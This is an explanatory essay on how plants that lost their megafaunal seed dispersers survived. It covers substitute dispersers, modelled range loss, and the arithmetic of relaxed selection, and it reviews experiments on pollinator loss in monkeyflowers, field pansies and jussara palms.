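Still, Mittelman and colleagues count 42 species with fruits of the few-seeded elephant type that agoutis eat or carry. Half are palms, and nearly all the reports describe agoutis as useful dispersers. But in one study, agoutis ate every seed they took from the palm *Syagrus romanzoffiana*.

Plotkin also pointed out that rodents were probably moving seeds while the gomphotheres were still alive. If so, the palms lost only one of at least two seed carriers, which helps explain why they survived but weakens the claim that they had depended on the giants.

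Agoutis mostly strip off the pulp and bury the seeds, so they can keep a tree species going without creating much selection for pulp, though *Predators and dispersers*, a study of rodents and one such plant, notes that rodents can also benefit from the flesh of some of these fruits. Still, the tree and its pulp may well have survived for different reasons.

### Birds, floods and regrowth

Some birds carry surprisingly large fruit. *Seed dispersal by macaws shapes the landscape of an Amazonian ecosystem* records three species of macaw moving motacú palm seeds 204 times in the Beni region of Bolivia. Oilbirds carry seeds much further. For *Oilbirds disperse large seeds at longer distance than extinct megafauna*, Stevenson, Cardona and colleagues (2021) fitted oilbirds with GPS trackers and estimated that the birds carry seeds an average of 10.1 kilometres, and sometimes more than 47. The widest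 seed the oilbirds dispersed measured 29 millimetres. Many of the plants that lost their main seed carriers have seeds no wider than that, but oilbirds can disperse only those whose fruit they eat.

Water also carries seeds. In the Pantanal wetland, most species with megafaunal fruits now rely on seasonal floods and on tapirs, cattle and feral pigs that occasionally eat the fruit. But flooding can't explain how all the species survived, because about 55 percent of those that Guimarães and colleagues studied grow in forest that does not flood. Gravity moves seeds too, but seldom far. A few species hardly need their seeds moved. The seeds of the palm *Attalea speciosa* are so well protected against seed-eaters that they can survive beneath the parent.

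Many of the trees can also do without seeds for a while. Guimarães and colleagues report that 84 percent of the species sprout vigorously after damage or spread by shoots. When a fallen tree grows a new trunk from its base, the same individual keeps its place in the forest for another lifetime, so the population needs fewer seedlings to stay stable. However, regrowth can't spread the species to new areas.

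### People and their livestock

People were in the Americas before the last of the great mammals disappeared, and they were soon using some of the same plants. *Trans–Holocene Bayesian chronology for tree and field crop use* dates the first squashes and bottle gourds at El Gigante, a rock shelter in Honduras, to about 11,000 years ago.

Squashes are the best case for people having rescued a plant that lost its seed carriers. Their wild ancestors had bitter flesh and tough rinds, and Yong (2015) explains in *Why Pumpkins And Squashes Aren't Extinct* that they relied on animals like mammoths to break them open and spread the seeds. Kistler, Newsom and colleagues (2015) argue in *Gourds and squashes (Cucurbita spp.) adapted to megafaunal extinction and ecological anachronism* that the extinctions removed both these carriers and the open, trampled ground that heavy animals had maintained, which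 other vegetation then covered. Human settlements provided disturbed soil and people willing to move the seeds. The argument draws on DNA from 91 ancient, wild and domesticated plants, which suggests that wild squashes were once far more widespread.

People, the squashes' new partner, changed the fruit. They domesticated five species of squash independently, and *The domestication of Cucurbita argyrosperma* lists the changes these crops tend to share, including larger fruits and the loss of the bitter compounds. Squashes therefore show that a plant can survive by changing partners, but they are poor evidence that the traits which suited the old partner will last.

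In *Origins of the Apple* (2019), Spengler argues that large apples evolved in Eurasia to attract large mammals (those over 40 kilograms). Apple seeds are small enough for bears and other medium-sized animals to disperse, so the trees' carriers became scarcer but did not disappear. The remaining carriers may not have been enough. Among European wild apples, the species with bigger fruit have smaller ranges, although Europe has only a handful of species to compare.

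People then spread apples largely by grafting, joining a cutting from one tree to the roots of another to grow a copy of the first tree. Grafting lets growers keep a large-fruited tree going for centuries without further evolution. When apples grow wild from seed, their fruit often reverts to looking like that of their wild ancestors.

The avocado is the most famous of these plants. Blonder (2018), in *New paper in PNAS*, lists it among the fruits that ground sloths and gomphotheres once spread. It may have needed less human help after those animals died out than popular accounts suggest, in which people saved it from extinction. Mittelman has watched agoutis carry off whole avocados 8 centimetres across. Because an agouti grips the fruit with its teeth instead of swallowing it, it can move fruit that a much larger animal could not swallow. Shop avocados are also a poor guide to the ancient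 partnership, because growers have spent thousands of years selecting for more flesh.

In *Human diets drive range expansion of megafauna-dispersed fruit species*, van Zonneveld, Larranaga and Blonder (2018) compared Central and South American plants eaten by both humans and megafauna with plants eaten only by megafauna. The first group included 61 wild species and the second 30. They concluded that human use had expanded ranges that would otherwise have shrunk. It is hard to tell whether human use caused the wider ranges, since people are more likely to start eating a fruit that already grows in many places. But people have carried food plants around for thousands of years, and it would be odd if this had no effect on where the plants grow.

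Livestock arrived too late to explain much of the plants' survival. Horses now disperse jicaro, and cattle and pigs disperse other species, but Europeans brought these animals only about 500 years ago, when the trees had already survived some 95 percent of the time since the extinctions. Some farm animals are also poor substitutes. Spengler notes that apples lie rotting in cow pastures and that cattle, which chew their food twice, are more likely to destroy the seeds.

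### What the substitutes did not restore

Doughty, Wolf and colleagues (2016), in *Megafauna extinction, tree species range reduction, and carbon storage in Amazonian forests*, tried to estimate how much range the trees had lost. They first compared existing ranges and found that the 63 tree species with megafaunal fruits had ranges 26 percent smaller, on average, than those of 194 species that other animals disperse.

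This difference between two groups of living trees does not show that any range shrank. Species with larger seeds also had somewhat smaller ranges among the ordinary animal-dispersed trees, so large seeds may limit a tree's range for reasons unrelated to gomphotheres.

Doughty and colleagues therefore modelled how losing the largest animals should have changed the distance seeds travelled. Large animals walk further in a day and hold food in their guts for longer. In their model, a mammal weighing M kilograms walks 0.32 × M^0.43 kilometres a day and holds food in its gut for 0.29 × M^0.28 days. A 3,000-kilogram animal therefore walks about 10 kilometres a day and keeps a seed for 2.7 days, covering 27 kilometres before it drops the seed. A 10-kilogram animal covers about half a kilometre. Because animals double back, the model treats their path as a random walk, so seeds land much closer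 to the tree than the total distance walked. It also accounts for how many animals of each size a forest can feed and how wide a seed each can swallow. When the researchers removed the four largest species, the average distance a 2-gram seed travelled fell from 5 kilometres to 1.

The researchers put those distances into a simulated forest. Every ten years each tree had a one in ten chance of dying, and a seed could fill the gap only if a parent stood near enough. Over 10,000 years the species' range shrank by about 31 percent and its population by about 54 percent. The population fell by more because the trees became clumped, leaving empty stretches inside the old boundary. Spread over 100 generations, the 54 percent loss is less than 1 percent per generation, too little for an ecologist to detect in a lifetime of fieldwork. When the researchers let the simulation continue, the species died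 out after an average of 26,600 years.

The simulated 31 percent is close to the observed 26 percent, but this match gives little reason to trust the model. The researchers had to guess several inputs, including the share of an animal's diet that one tree species supplies, which they varied from 0.1 to 10 percent. The model also does not properly represent rodents that bury seeds, and it leaves out birds, even though oilbirds alone carry some seeds twice as far as the model's complete set of extinct giants. The date of extinction is best read as an illustration of how slow such a decline could be.

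Separate evidence gives some support to the idea that the decline is unfinished. *Frugivore-fruit size relationships between palms and mammals* tests how well the size of the largest mammals in a region predicts the size of its largest palm fruits. In the American tropics, the prediction is as good or slightly better when it includes the extinct mammals. The paper concludes that palm communities there have not yet adjusted to the loss of these mammals.

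Plants move genes between populations through both seeds and pollen, a process called gene flow. Guimarães and colleagues expected the loss of large animals to have reduced gene flow, leaving populations less diverse and more different from one another. They cited several Brazilian trees that fit this prediction. Collevatti, Lima and Ballesteros-Mejia (2019), in *Megafauna Seed Dispersal in the Neotropics*, checked it against genetic studies of 102 plant species and found no significant difference between plants with megafaunal fruits and the rest.

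Collevatti and colleagues' result is solid for genetic diversity but weak for differences between populations, where the data could easily have missed a real effect. They also suggest that too few generations may have passed for the loss of seed carriers to show. Pollen may also have kept genes moving. Bees and bats can carry it between distant trees whose seeds don't travel, and in their data, how a plant breeds matters more to its genetics than whether its fruit is megafaunal. But pollen can't found a new population, so a tree species could keep its genetic diversity and still be unable to follow a shifting climate or return to a valley where it had died out.

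### Shrinking fruit and missing species

As with Madagascar's smaller seeds, a fall in the average size of a forest's fruit could come from evolution or from the loss of species. If a forest had five species with fruits 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres wide and lost the two with the largest fruit, the average would drop from 6 centimetres to 4 without any plant changing. Both processes seem to have affected palms. Spengler cites a study that found smaller fruits and a higher rate of extinction among large-fruited species after they lost their dispersers. Researchers therefore have to follow a trait within a single line of descent to measure how fast it decays.

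A species can also die out before its traits decay. If a fruit would take 50,000 years to shrink but its tree dies out after 26,600, the fruit disappears at full size. Even a trait that decays very slowly may therefore not provide a lasting benefit, because the benefit ends when its provider disappears.

Studying only living species can make losing a seed carrier look safer than it was. Guimarães and colleagues acknowledge that a few species besides their 103 may have died out after the animals did, but nobody knows how many. If there were once 110 such species, the loss killed few of them, but if there were 300, it killed about two-thirds. The surviving trees would look the same in either case, and each would have some good explanation for its survival, such as rodents that spread its seeds or the ability to resprout from a stump. Even the high share of species that resprout may partly result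 from the extinctions, if the trees that couldn't resprout died out.

Squashes offer rare evidence of plants now missing from the wild. Kistler said in Popular Science's *Domestication Saved Pumpkins And Squash From Extinction* that one of the common types of canned pumpkin in the United States has no known wild counterpart today. Botanists know of this plant because farmers kept growing it. A wild tree that lost its last seed carrier and had no farmer to grow it would probably have left no living trace.

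## How costs and mutations remove a trait that no longer helps

A tree species that outlives the animals that spread its seeds still has to grow its fruit. Whether the fruit stays the same size depends on how much the pulp still benefits the tree, how many resources it takes to grow, and how often mutations damage the genes that produce it. Lahti and colleagues combine these factors in a framework for predicting whether a trait under relaxed selection will persist, shrink or disappear.

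### Benefits that remain

A trait can lose one use and keep others. Many plants make tannins, bitter compounds that work against many kinds of plant-eaters, so they can still protect a plant that people have moved to a region with different plant-eaters. The bushcricket *Poecilimon intermedius* reproduces without mating, so it no longer needs to hear a mate, and its hearing organs have become smaller. But it can still hear, and Lahti and colleagues suggest this may help it avoid bats.

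A trait that loses only some of its use may shrink without disappearing. Some plants form seeds without fertilisation but still need pollen to start the food store inside the seed. Pollen has lost one of its two uses in these plants, so they would be expected to make less of it but not stop. Fruit could shrink in the same way if a tree needed less pulp to attract agoutis than it once needed to attract gomphotheres.

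### Two kinds of cost

A constitutive cost is a disadvantage that comes with a trait wherever an organism builds it. Some *Culex* mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered form of an enzyme that the poison normally attacks. The altered enzyme works less well in the mosquito's nervous system, and resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller, survive the winter less often and fall prey more easily. The protection outweighs these disadvantages where people spray, but when spraying stops, the mosquitoes keep the disadvantages without the benefit.

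A contingent cost arises only in certain environments. Sticklebacks are small fish, and those in the sea have bony plates that protect them from larger fish. Many populations that settled in lakes with fewer such predators have lost much of this armour. Lahti explains in NESCent's *Study examines the evolutionary fate of 'useless' traits* that building the armour takes a lot of energy and minerals. But growing plates slows a young stickleback down only in fresh water, possibly because it contains less of the material for making them.

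Pulp probably has both kinds of cost. A tree puts sugar into it whether or not any animal comes, which is a constitutive cost. Pulp that rots on the ground can also kill the seeds inside, as it does in jicaro fruits that no horse has opened. This cost is contingent because it arises only where the animals are missing, so the extinctions may have made the pulp of some trees harmful as well as useless.

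Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, call this second situation reversed selection, in which a trait that used to raise fitness now lowers it. They expect such traits to disappear sooner than traits that have merely stopped helping. Insects and other arthropods that no longer reproduce sexually offer some support, since the females' sexual traits seem to have shrunk more than the males'. These traits are more likely to lower fitness in females, while selection hardly acts on the males' traits because males are rare or leave no offspring.

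Some drawbacks of keeping a trait are hard to guess from the trait itself. In the blind cavefish *Astyanax mexicanus*, stronger activity of one gene pathway kills the developing lens of the eye and gives the fish more taste buds. If taste helps a fish find food in the dark, selection for taste may have helped remove the eyes. Genes that affect more than one trait can also preserve a useless trait, an effect Lahti and colleagues call buttressing pleiotropy.

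The framework predicts that costly traits decay quickly and less costly ones slowly. Until the late 1990s, biologists generally assumed that useless traits cost nothing and faded gradually. Lahti and colleagues report that most studies looking specifically for a role for selection have since found one. That may overstate how common costs are, since researchers are more likely to look for a cost where they already suspect one. The predicted speeds remain largely untested in the wild, because few researchers have measured the costs well and often nobody knows exactly when selection relaxed.

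### The arithmetic of a small cost

Even without measured costs, one can calculate how large a cost would have to be to make a difference. Imagine a tree species with two heritable forms, one with thick pulp and one with thin. Thick-pulped trees make up 99 percent of the population, so the odds are 99 to 1. If the extra pulp reduces a tree's surviving offspring by 1 percent, the odds after one generation are 99 × 0.99 to 1, or about 98 to 1. A cost of a fraction s multiplies the odds by (1 − s) in every generation, so after n generations:

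odds = 99 × (1 − s)^n

If thick pulp lowers a tree's fitness by 1 percent (s = 0.01), thick-pulped trees still make up 97 percent of the population after 100 generations, or odds of about 36 to 1. If it lowers fitness by 10 percent, their share after the same time is below 1 percent, or odds of about 1 to 380.

| Cost per generation | Share with thick pulp after 100 generations | After 200 generations | Generations until the share is half |
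|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9% | 98.8% | about 4,600 |
| 1% | 97% | 93% | 457 |
| 3% | 82% | 18% | 151 |
| 5% | 37% | 0.3% | 90 |
| 10% | 0.3% | practically none | 44 |

If a generation lasts 100 years, 100 generations take 10,000 years, roughly the time since the American extinctions. A tenfold difference in how much the old fruit reduces a tree's fitness is therefore enough to leave nearly every tree still bearing it in one species and almost none in another.

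A trait with a small cost can decline unnoticed for a long time. At a cost of 1 percent, the thick-pulped form takes 457 generations to fall to half of the population and another 457 to fall to 1 percent. A botanist who found it at 97 percent after 10,000 years would see little sign that it was disappearing. A typical bird species goes through more than 3,300 generations in that time, enough for the same cost to remove the trait completely.

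The formula also works in reverse, giving a rough estimate of how much a trait reduced fitness from how quickly it disappeared. *Combating the Assumption of Evolutionary Progress* (Johnson, Lahti and Blumstein, 2012) describes the field crickets of Kauai in Hawaii, where the males' song attracts both females and a fly whose larvae live as parasites inside crickets. A mutation that removes the wing structures males use to sing spread from almost none of the males to 91 percent of them in 16 to 20 generations. If the mutation started at 1 percent, singing must have reduced a male's fitness by about 29 to 35 percent per generation.

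The crickets are only a rough equivalent. Silent males mate by waiting near singing ones and intercepting the females, so their advantage should shrink as singers become scarce. Song also still helped males find mates. The crickets therefore show how fast a strong new disadvantage can remove a trait, even one that still has a use.

### Decay without a cost

If thick pulp does not reduce a plant's survival or reproduction, only mutation and chance can remove it. Mutation tends to degrade a trait because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, a random change is more likely to damage a working structure than to improve it. *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates* adds that when selection no longer protects a gene at all, how fast it decays depends mainly on how often disabling mutations arise.

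If a disabling mutation arises in one of every 100,000 copies of a gene per generation, the share of working copies shrinks by an average of 0.001 percent each generation and reaches half after about 69,000 generations. For the tree, at 100 years per generation, that is 6.9 million years. After 10,000 years, only about 0.1 percent of the copies would have stopped working.

But most traits depend on more than one gene. If damage to any of 100 genes could spoil the pulp, the half-life would drop to about 690 generations. Lahti and colleagues describe a study of trembling aspen, which can spread for a very long time by sending up new stems from its roots. The researchers counted viable pollen in clones of different ages and estimated that a clone's sexual fitness falls by 0.01 to 0.1 percent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 700 to 7,000 years. Neutral decay can therefore be considerable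 within 10,000 years when many mutations can harm a trait, but nobody knows whether pulp is as vulnerable as pollen.

Whether a cost is small enough to ignore depends on the size of the population. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026) worked this out in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* for bacteria that survive starvation as dormant cells called spores. Forming and reviving a spore takes about a tenth of a cell's energy budget. A bacterium with a steady food supply typically leaves its spore genes switched off, but it still copies them every time it divides. Earlier models had suggested that neutral mutations would take about 100 million generations to destroy the unused ability to form spores.

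Karakoç and colleagues asked whether the small saving from losing those genes could speed this up. In their formula, a mutation that saves a fraction s is 2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns)) times as likely to take over a population as one that makes no difference. N is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. For a saving of one part in ten million, this ratio is 1.01 in a population of 100,000 and 20 in a population of 100 million.

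They conclude that selection can favour deleting a stretch of DNA as long as a typical gene, although deletions arise only about a third as often as single-letter changes. They calculated this from measured mutation rates and estimated energy costs, and did not observe it directly. The calculation applies to enormous populations. A tree species has far fewer members, so savings that small would make almost no difference to its fruit.

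### What the tree example leaves out

In the tree example, one gene with two forms determines pulp thickness. Fruit size usually depends on many genes, though. If trees already differ in all of them, the average fruit can start to shrink immediately, without any single variant taking over.

It also starts with thin pulp in 1 percent of the trees. If the thin form began as a new mutation in one tree out of a million, it would need about 131 generations to reach half of the trees at a 10 percent cost, instead of 44. It would probably never get there, because most new mutations, even helpful ones, disappear by chance while they are rare. A standard approximation in population genetics gives a new mutation with a 10 percent advantage about a one in five chance of lasting.

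Trees also carry two copies of most genes. If thin pulp appeared only in trees with two copies of the thin variant, and that variant made up 1 percent of all copies, only one tree in 10,000 would have thin pulp. With so few trees affected, selection would need more than 900 generations to bring the variant to half of all copies, even if thick pulp reduced a tree's reproduction by 10 percent. Mutations that disable a gene often behave this way, so the table may overstate how fast the trait decays.

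Migration can speed up the loss of a trait. After cadmium pollution was cleaned up, the worm *Limnodrilus hoffmeisteri* lost its resistance to the metal within 9 to 18 generations. Lahti and colleagues suspect that worms without resistance moved in from unpolluted places nearby, so selection may not have been the only cause.

The cost of a trait may also change. In one population of potato beetles in New England, one of the costs of insecticide resistance fell between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genetic changes compensated for it. Shrinking can also lower a trait's cost. Rayner and colleagues note that selection may reduce a trait until what remains has too small a cost for selection to remove, leaving only neutral decay. A fruit could therefore lose half its pulp in a few dozen generations and keep the rest for a very long time.

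### Whether too few generations have passed

Janzen and Martin argued that too few tree generations had passed since the extinctions for the fruits to have changed much. Guimarães and colleagues date the main South American extinctions to about 10,500 years ago and estimate that some tropical trees have gone through 100 to 200 generations since then, which implies one generation every 50 to 105 years.

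The thick-pulped form would fall to half in 100 generations if thick pulp reduced fitness by about 4.5 percent, or in 200 generations if the reduction were about 2.3 percent. Janzen and Martin's argument therefore works well if the reduction is 1 percent or less. It fails at 10 percent, unless trees with thinner pulp were extremely rare or the variant was hidden in the way just described.

Nobody seems to have measured this cost in a tree that has lost its main seed carriers. Weight is a poor guide to it, even when a fruit is more than half flesh, because fresh pulp is mostly water and a tree makes its sugar from sunlight, air and water. Seeds need more of the scarcer nutrients, such as nitrogen and phosphorus. Saving sugar also benefits a tree only if it can use the sugar well. If it made extra seeds and nearly all of them died beneath it, it would gain few surviving offspring. But if rotting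 pulp kills many of the seeds inside, the cost could be well above 10 percent.

The pulp may have lasted because it still attracts some useful animals, so the fruit's survival doesn't show that making pulp is only a small burden on the tree. Explaining the survival by a small burden would be circular if the survival were the only evidence that the burden is small. An independent estimate would require following the seedlings of trees of one species that differ in how much pulp they make.

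Short-lived plants have had enough generations to lose a trait that is even slightly harmful. Many wild squashes live for only a year, so they have had about 10,000 generations in 10,000 years. Over that many generations, a form that left just 0.1 percent fewer offspring would fall from 99 percent of the population to less than 1 percent. If the hard rinds of wild squashes are left over from the age of mammoths, something other than lack of time must have preserved them.

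### Bacteria that stopped swimming

Costs are easier to measure in bacteria, which can go through hundreds of generations in a few months. In *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, Hall and Colegrave (2008) grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which swims using threads called flagella, in tubes of liquid that they kept shaking. The shaking made food equally available everywhere, so swimming should have brought little or no advantage, but the bacteria still had to put energy into their flagella.

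Hall and Colegrave expected building flagella to limit a cell's growth more when food was scarce, since a well-fed cell may have enough for both. To test this, they kept eight separate populations at each of six food levels, the richest with 32 times as much food as the poorest, and moved a sample of each population into fresh liquid 50 times. To measure swimming, they put a drop of bacteria on soft jelly and checked how far the cells had spread after a day.

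Swimming declined most where food was scarcest. It fell significantly at every level except the richest.

The second half of the experiment, reported in full in Hall's *Experimental Evolution with Bacteria in Complex Environments* (2009), tested directly whether the ability to swim reduces growth. The researchers took 78 strains from one of the evolved populations and measured how well each swam and how well it grew at every food level. At the three poorest levels, better swimmers grew less. At the three richest, swimming and growth had no reliable link. The ability to swim thus decayed fastest where it reduced growth most. This strongly supports the framework's main prediction, because the experiment used a single species and only the food supply differed.

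The evidence for neutral decay at the richer levels is weaker. Swimming fell significantly at two of the three levels where the researchers had found no cost. Hall attributes this to neutral mutations, but they seem to accumulate too slowly to explain it. Even if one cell in 100,000 lost the ability to swim in each generation, only about half a percent of the cells would have lost it after 500 generations. Some populations could lose more if the mutations spread alongside useful ones, but this would not raise the average loss. It seems more likely that swimming had a small cost that the test on 78 strains failed to detect.

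The researchers had expected swimming to decline as growth improved wherever selection was acting. Instead, growth rose mainly in the first ten transfers, while swimming declined steadily throughout. Hall suggests that mutations with large benefits spread first and that losing flagella brought a smaller benefit. Hall also could not rule out that some populations had evolved higher mutation rates.

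If trees resemble these bacteria, making useless pulp should burden them least on rich soil. Guimarães and colleagues summarise Janzen and Martin as saying that the trees whose fruits are probably leftovers grow on gently sloping valley bottoms where water has deposited soil. Such soil is often fertile, so large fruits may have lasted there partly because the trees had nutrients to spare. Botanists could test this guess by comparing trees of one species on rich and poor soil.

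### Losing an ability that a partner supplies

The partner that receives a benefit can also lose traits. In *Ecological interactions drive evolutionary loss of traits*, Ellers, Kiers and colleagues (2012) call it compensated trait loss when a species loses an ability because another species supplies what the ability used to provide. These losses have often gone unnoticed because the species still gets what it needs while its partner is present.

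Most mammals, for example, make their own vitamin C, but humans and many other primates cannot. Their ancestors ate so much fruit that making the vitamin brought no advantage, and mutations disabled a gene needed for it. The loss did no harm until people went without fresh fruit and vegetables. Sailors did so on long voyages between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, and many developed scurvy.

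Ants that depend entirely on certain acacias no longer have a working gut enzyme for splitting ordinary sugar into simpler sugars. The trees feed them nectar in which the same kind of enzyme has already split the sugar. Related ants that use the trees only some of the time still have a working version. Other ants prefer nectar with ordinary sugar, so the acacias' nectar may also help keep outsiders away.

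Such a loss happens through the same process as the loss of pulp. Once a partner supplies the vitamin or the enzyme, an organism gains nothing by making its own, so the ability disappears quickly if it uses a lot of resources and slowly if it uses few. The loss is sometimes reversible. Wasps and other insects whose young feed inside or on another insect have repeatedly lost the ability to turn sugar into fat, since they can take fat from their hosts, but several species have regained it.

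As evidence of compensated trait loss, Ellers and colleagues would ideally want damaged or silent genes, a family tree showing that the ancestors had the ability, and an experiment showing that the partner supplies the missing function. Many of the cases they list have only one of these.

Compensated trait loss can make an optional partnership essential to a species' survival. If the partner then dies out, the dependent species may die out too, unless it finds a replacement or regains the lost ability. Pea aphids rely on bacteria in their bodies for some essential nutrients, and in one experiment another kind of bacterium took over from the usual one. But Ellers and colleagues doubt that long-lived, slowly evolving species could form new partnerships fast enough.

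Dependence protects a service when the provider is the one that depends on the exchange. Aphids, for example, feed bacteria that make nutrients the aphids can no longer make, so an aphid that stopped supporting its bacteria would harm itself. The recipient's dependence does not by itself keep the supply going. A fruit tree gains nothing from monkeys' need for vitamin C, so selection favours feeding them only if that helps the tree leave more offspring, for instance because they spread its seeds. When only the recipient depends on the exchange, a long-lasting supply can leave it worse prepared when the supply stops, because it has had more time to lose its ability to make what it receives.

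## How quickly plants have changed after losing ants, pollinators or seed carriers

Nobody seems to have measured how much making useless pulp harms a tree, but researchers have measured how fast several other plants changed after a partner disappeared or became scarce. The fastest changes took about a year in a greenhouse, while the slowest happened sometime in the last several million years, in tropical plants that used to house ants.

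Plants that lose their bees gain less from making nectar, but they also set less seed, and selection then favours those that can reproduce without bees. This new pressure can change plants much faster than relaxed selection would, so a fast change does not necessarily mean that a useless trait decays quickly.

### Monkeyflowers without bumblebees

The yellow monkeyflower (*Mimulus guttatus*), a wildflower of western North America, relies mostly on bees for pollination. Its flowers can also pollinate themselves, but not very well, because the anthers, which release pollen, sit some distance from the stigma, which receives it. In "Rapid evolution caused by pollinator loss in *Mimulus guttatus*," Bodbyl-Roels and Kelly (2011) tested how the plants evolve without bees. They started four equivalent populations in a greenhouse, gave bumblebees to two, and let all four evolve for five generations.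 Bodbyl puts the total at about 40,000 plants.

The plants without bees did very badly at first. Busch, Bodbyl‐Roels and colleagues (2022) continued the experiment to nine generations and reported in *Pollinator loss causes rapid adaptive evolution of selfing* how much seed the average plant produced. The figures below are averages of the two populations in each group.

| Generation | Seed per plant without bees | Seed per plant with bees | Without bees, as a share of with bees |
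|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 mg | 7.9 mg | 18% |
| 2 | 0.5 mg | 10.6 mg | 4% |
| 5 | 6.2 mg | 11.5 mg | 54% |
| 6 | 0.3 mg | 2.7 mg | 12% |
| 9 | 2.0 mg | 11.9 mg | 17% |

The recovery by the fifth generation made the experiment well known, and Bodbyl describes it as a tenfold increase in the capacity to self-fertilise. But seed output fell back in the sixth generation, and by the ninth the plants without bees were doing no better compared with the plants with bees than they had at the start. The fifth generation had unusually few plants, so each probably had more light and water. Seed output in the greenhouse is therefore an unreliable measure of how much the plants had evolved.

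Flower shape is better evidence. When the researchers grew descendants of all four populations, the gap between anther and stigma was clearly shorter in descendants of the populations that had evolved without bees, and plants with a shorter gap set more seed by themselves.

The trait that prevented the plants from setting seed changed within five generations, but the petals did not shrink, even though there were no pollinators to attract. Denim and Tweed's *Deprived of pollinators, flowers evolve to do without* (2011), a blog post about the experiment, suggests two possible reasons. Greenhouse plants may have had resources to spare, or selection for smaller petals may have been weak compared with selection for setting any seed at all. A lack of genetic variation is an unlikely reason, because the researchers had bred the founders by crossing small-flowered plants with large-flowered ones.

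In *Experimental evolution suggests rapid assembly of the ‘selfing syndrome’ from standing variation*, Tusuubira and Kelly (2024) ran a larger version with 20 populations over ten generations of about seven weeks each. They controlled the pollination themselves instead of using bees. Four populations reproduced only through crosses between plants, eight only through self-fertilisation, and eight through both. In the populations that only self-fertilised, the gap between anther and stigma narrowed by 26 percent, or about 3 percent per generation. A flower left alone set 37.9 seeds on average, compared with 20.3 in the ancestors.

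The flowers in these populations also became smaller, but mainly because of inbreeding. Self-fertilisation leaves a plant with more genes in two identical copies, which tends to make it less vigorous even without selection. Tusuubira and Kelly checked for this by crossing unrelated plants within each population and measuring the offspring. Flower size then no longer differed between treatments, but the gap still did. A botanist who only compared flowers before and after the loss of pollinators could easily mistake the effect of inbreeding for the decay of a useless trait.

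The populations that reproduced only through crosses also became less able to self-fertilise. After ten generations, a flower left alone set only 10.3 seeds, half as many as in the ancestors. Tusuubira and Kelly call this rapid atrophy. New mutations could not have caused it so quickly, so the plants must already have differed in this ability, and selection probably favoured those with less of it, though why is unclear. The researchers pollinated only plants that were in flower on two particular days, which favoured fast developers with small flowers, and the weaker ability to self-fertilise may have been a side effect. When the researchers pollinated the flowers by hand, they produced about as much seed as those in the other treatments, so the plants had not simply become infertile.

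A plant can also end up with a less effective partner rather than none. In *Real-time divergent evolution in plants driven by pollinators*, Gervasi and Schiestl (2017) used either bumblebees or hoverflies, which are less effective pollinators, to pollinate successive generations of a fast-growing kind of field mustard (*Brassica rapa*). Within nine generations, the plants pollinated by hoverflies had become shorter, less fragrant and better at pollinating themselves. Their nectar and flower size had not changed.

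### Pansies near Paris

Wild flowers have changed within a few decades. In *Ongoing convergent evolution of a selfing syndrome threatens plant–pollinator interactions*, Acoca‐Pidolle, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) studied the field pansy (*Viola arvensis*), an annual farmland weed. Botanical conservatories had stored seed collected from four places around Paris between 1992 and 2001, and in 2021 the researchers took new plants from the same places. They raised one generation from each period in the same conditions, so that the age of the stored seed would not distort the comparison, and then grew the offspring side by side.

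*Rapid adaptation of Viola arvensis to pollinator declines* (Kelly, 2024) reports that self-fertilisation had produced 54 percent of the old plants and 82 percent of the new ones. The new plants had 10 percent smaller flowers and made 20 percent less nectar, according to The New York Times' *Flowers are evolving to have less sex*, although the plants themselves were no smaller. The old and new plants in each of the four pairs were 20 to 29 years apart, or about 25 generations on average, so nectar fell by roughly 0.9 percent per generation. Bumblebees given a choice between the two visited the old plants more often.

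Kelly finds the evidence for natural selection unusually clear. The same traits shifted in the same direction in all four places, which would rarely happen by chance, and the researchers estimated that inbreeding explained only a small part of the change. A separate study, *Resurrection ecology in Viola arvensis*, found that flowers had also shrunk in another French population, where self-fertilisation rose from 68 percent in 1991 to 86 percent in 2012.

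It is less certain that a shortage of bees was the cause. Kelly says only that urbanisation "is thought to have reduced" pollinators around Paris. The stored seed is another possible weakness, because between a third and a half of it failed to germinate. If the surviving seeds came from plants with unusual flowers, the plants grown from them would not represent the old generation.

Both kinds of selection seem to have been at work. As bees became scarce, plants that relied on them were at a disadvantage, which created a new pressure towards self-fertilisation. Nectar also became less useful. Pierre-Olivier Cheptou, one of the researchers, suggested to The New York Times that nectar and showy flowers had become a burden, and that pansies now do better by putting the energy into growth and resistance to disease. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a reward shrank because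 it no longer brought the plant enough benefit. Some bees were still there to collect the nectar, and they got less of it.

Plants that pollinate themselves usually evolve to make less pollen, because little gets lost on the way. But when Acoca-Pidolle, Gauthier and Cheptou (2025), in *Changes in pollen production, pollen heteromorphism and ovule production with increased selfing*, counted the pollen grains and ovules (the parts that become seeds) in 400 of these pansies, they found no overall change in either. They suggest that selection on pollen numbers is weaker than on traits that directly affect pollination. Plants with less pollen may also tend to have fewer ovules, so making less pollen would mean producing fewer seeds.

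A shortage of pollinators can instead lead plants to evolve stronger ways of attracting them. Kelly describes a study of morning glories in which some populations evolved larger flowers and greater rewards over nine years. When bees are scarce, a plant can do better by fertilising itself or by competing harder for the remaining bees, but plants that cannot fertilise themselves have only the second option.

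### Palm seeds too wide for a thrush

The jussara palm (*Euterpe edulis*) grows in Brazil's Atlantic Forest. Toucans, cotingas and other large birds swallow its fruit and carry the seeds away, as do smaller birds such as thrushes. People have cleared much of this forest and hunted in it, and many of the remaining fragments no longer have the large birds. Mauro Galetti and colleagues measured more than 9,000 seeds from 22 populations and reported in *Science* in 2013 that the seeds were smaller where the large birds were gone. Seeds more than about 12 millimetres wide, which are too big for a thrush to swallow, had largely disappeared there.

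Galetti's team estimated that the change could have happened within a century, which is very few generations for a palm. *Tropical forest loss and geographic location drive the functional genomic diversity* gives the generation time as about 18 years, which would allow five or six generations. But *Balancing Harvesting and Conservation* (2026) reports that the palms typically start to reproduce at around 23 years old. If so, the average parent is older than that, and a century allows only about four generations.

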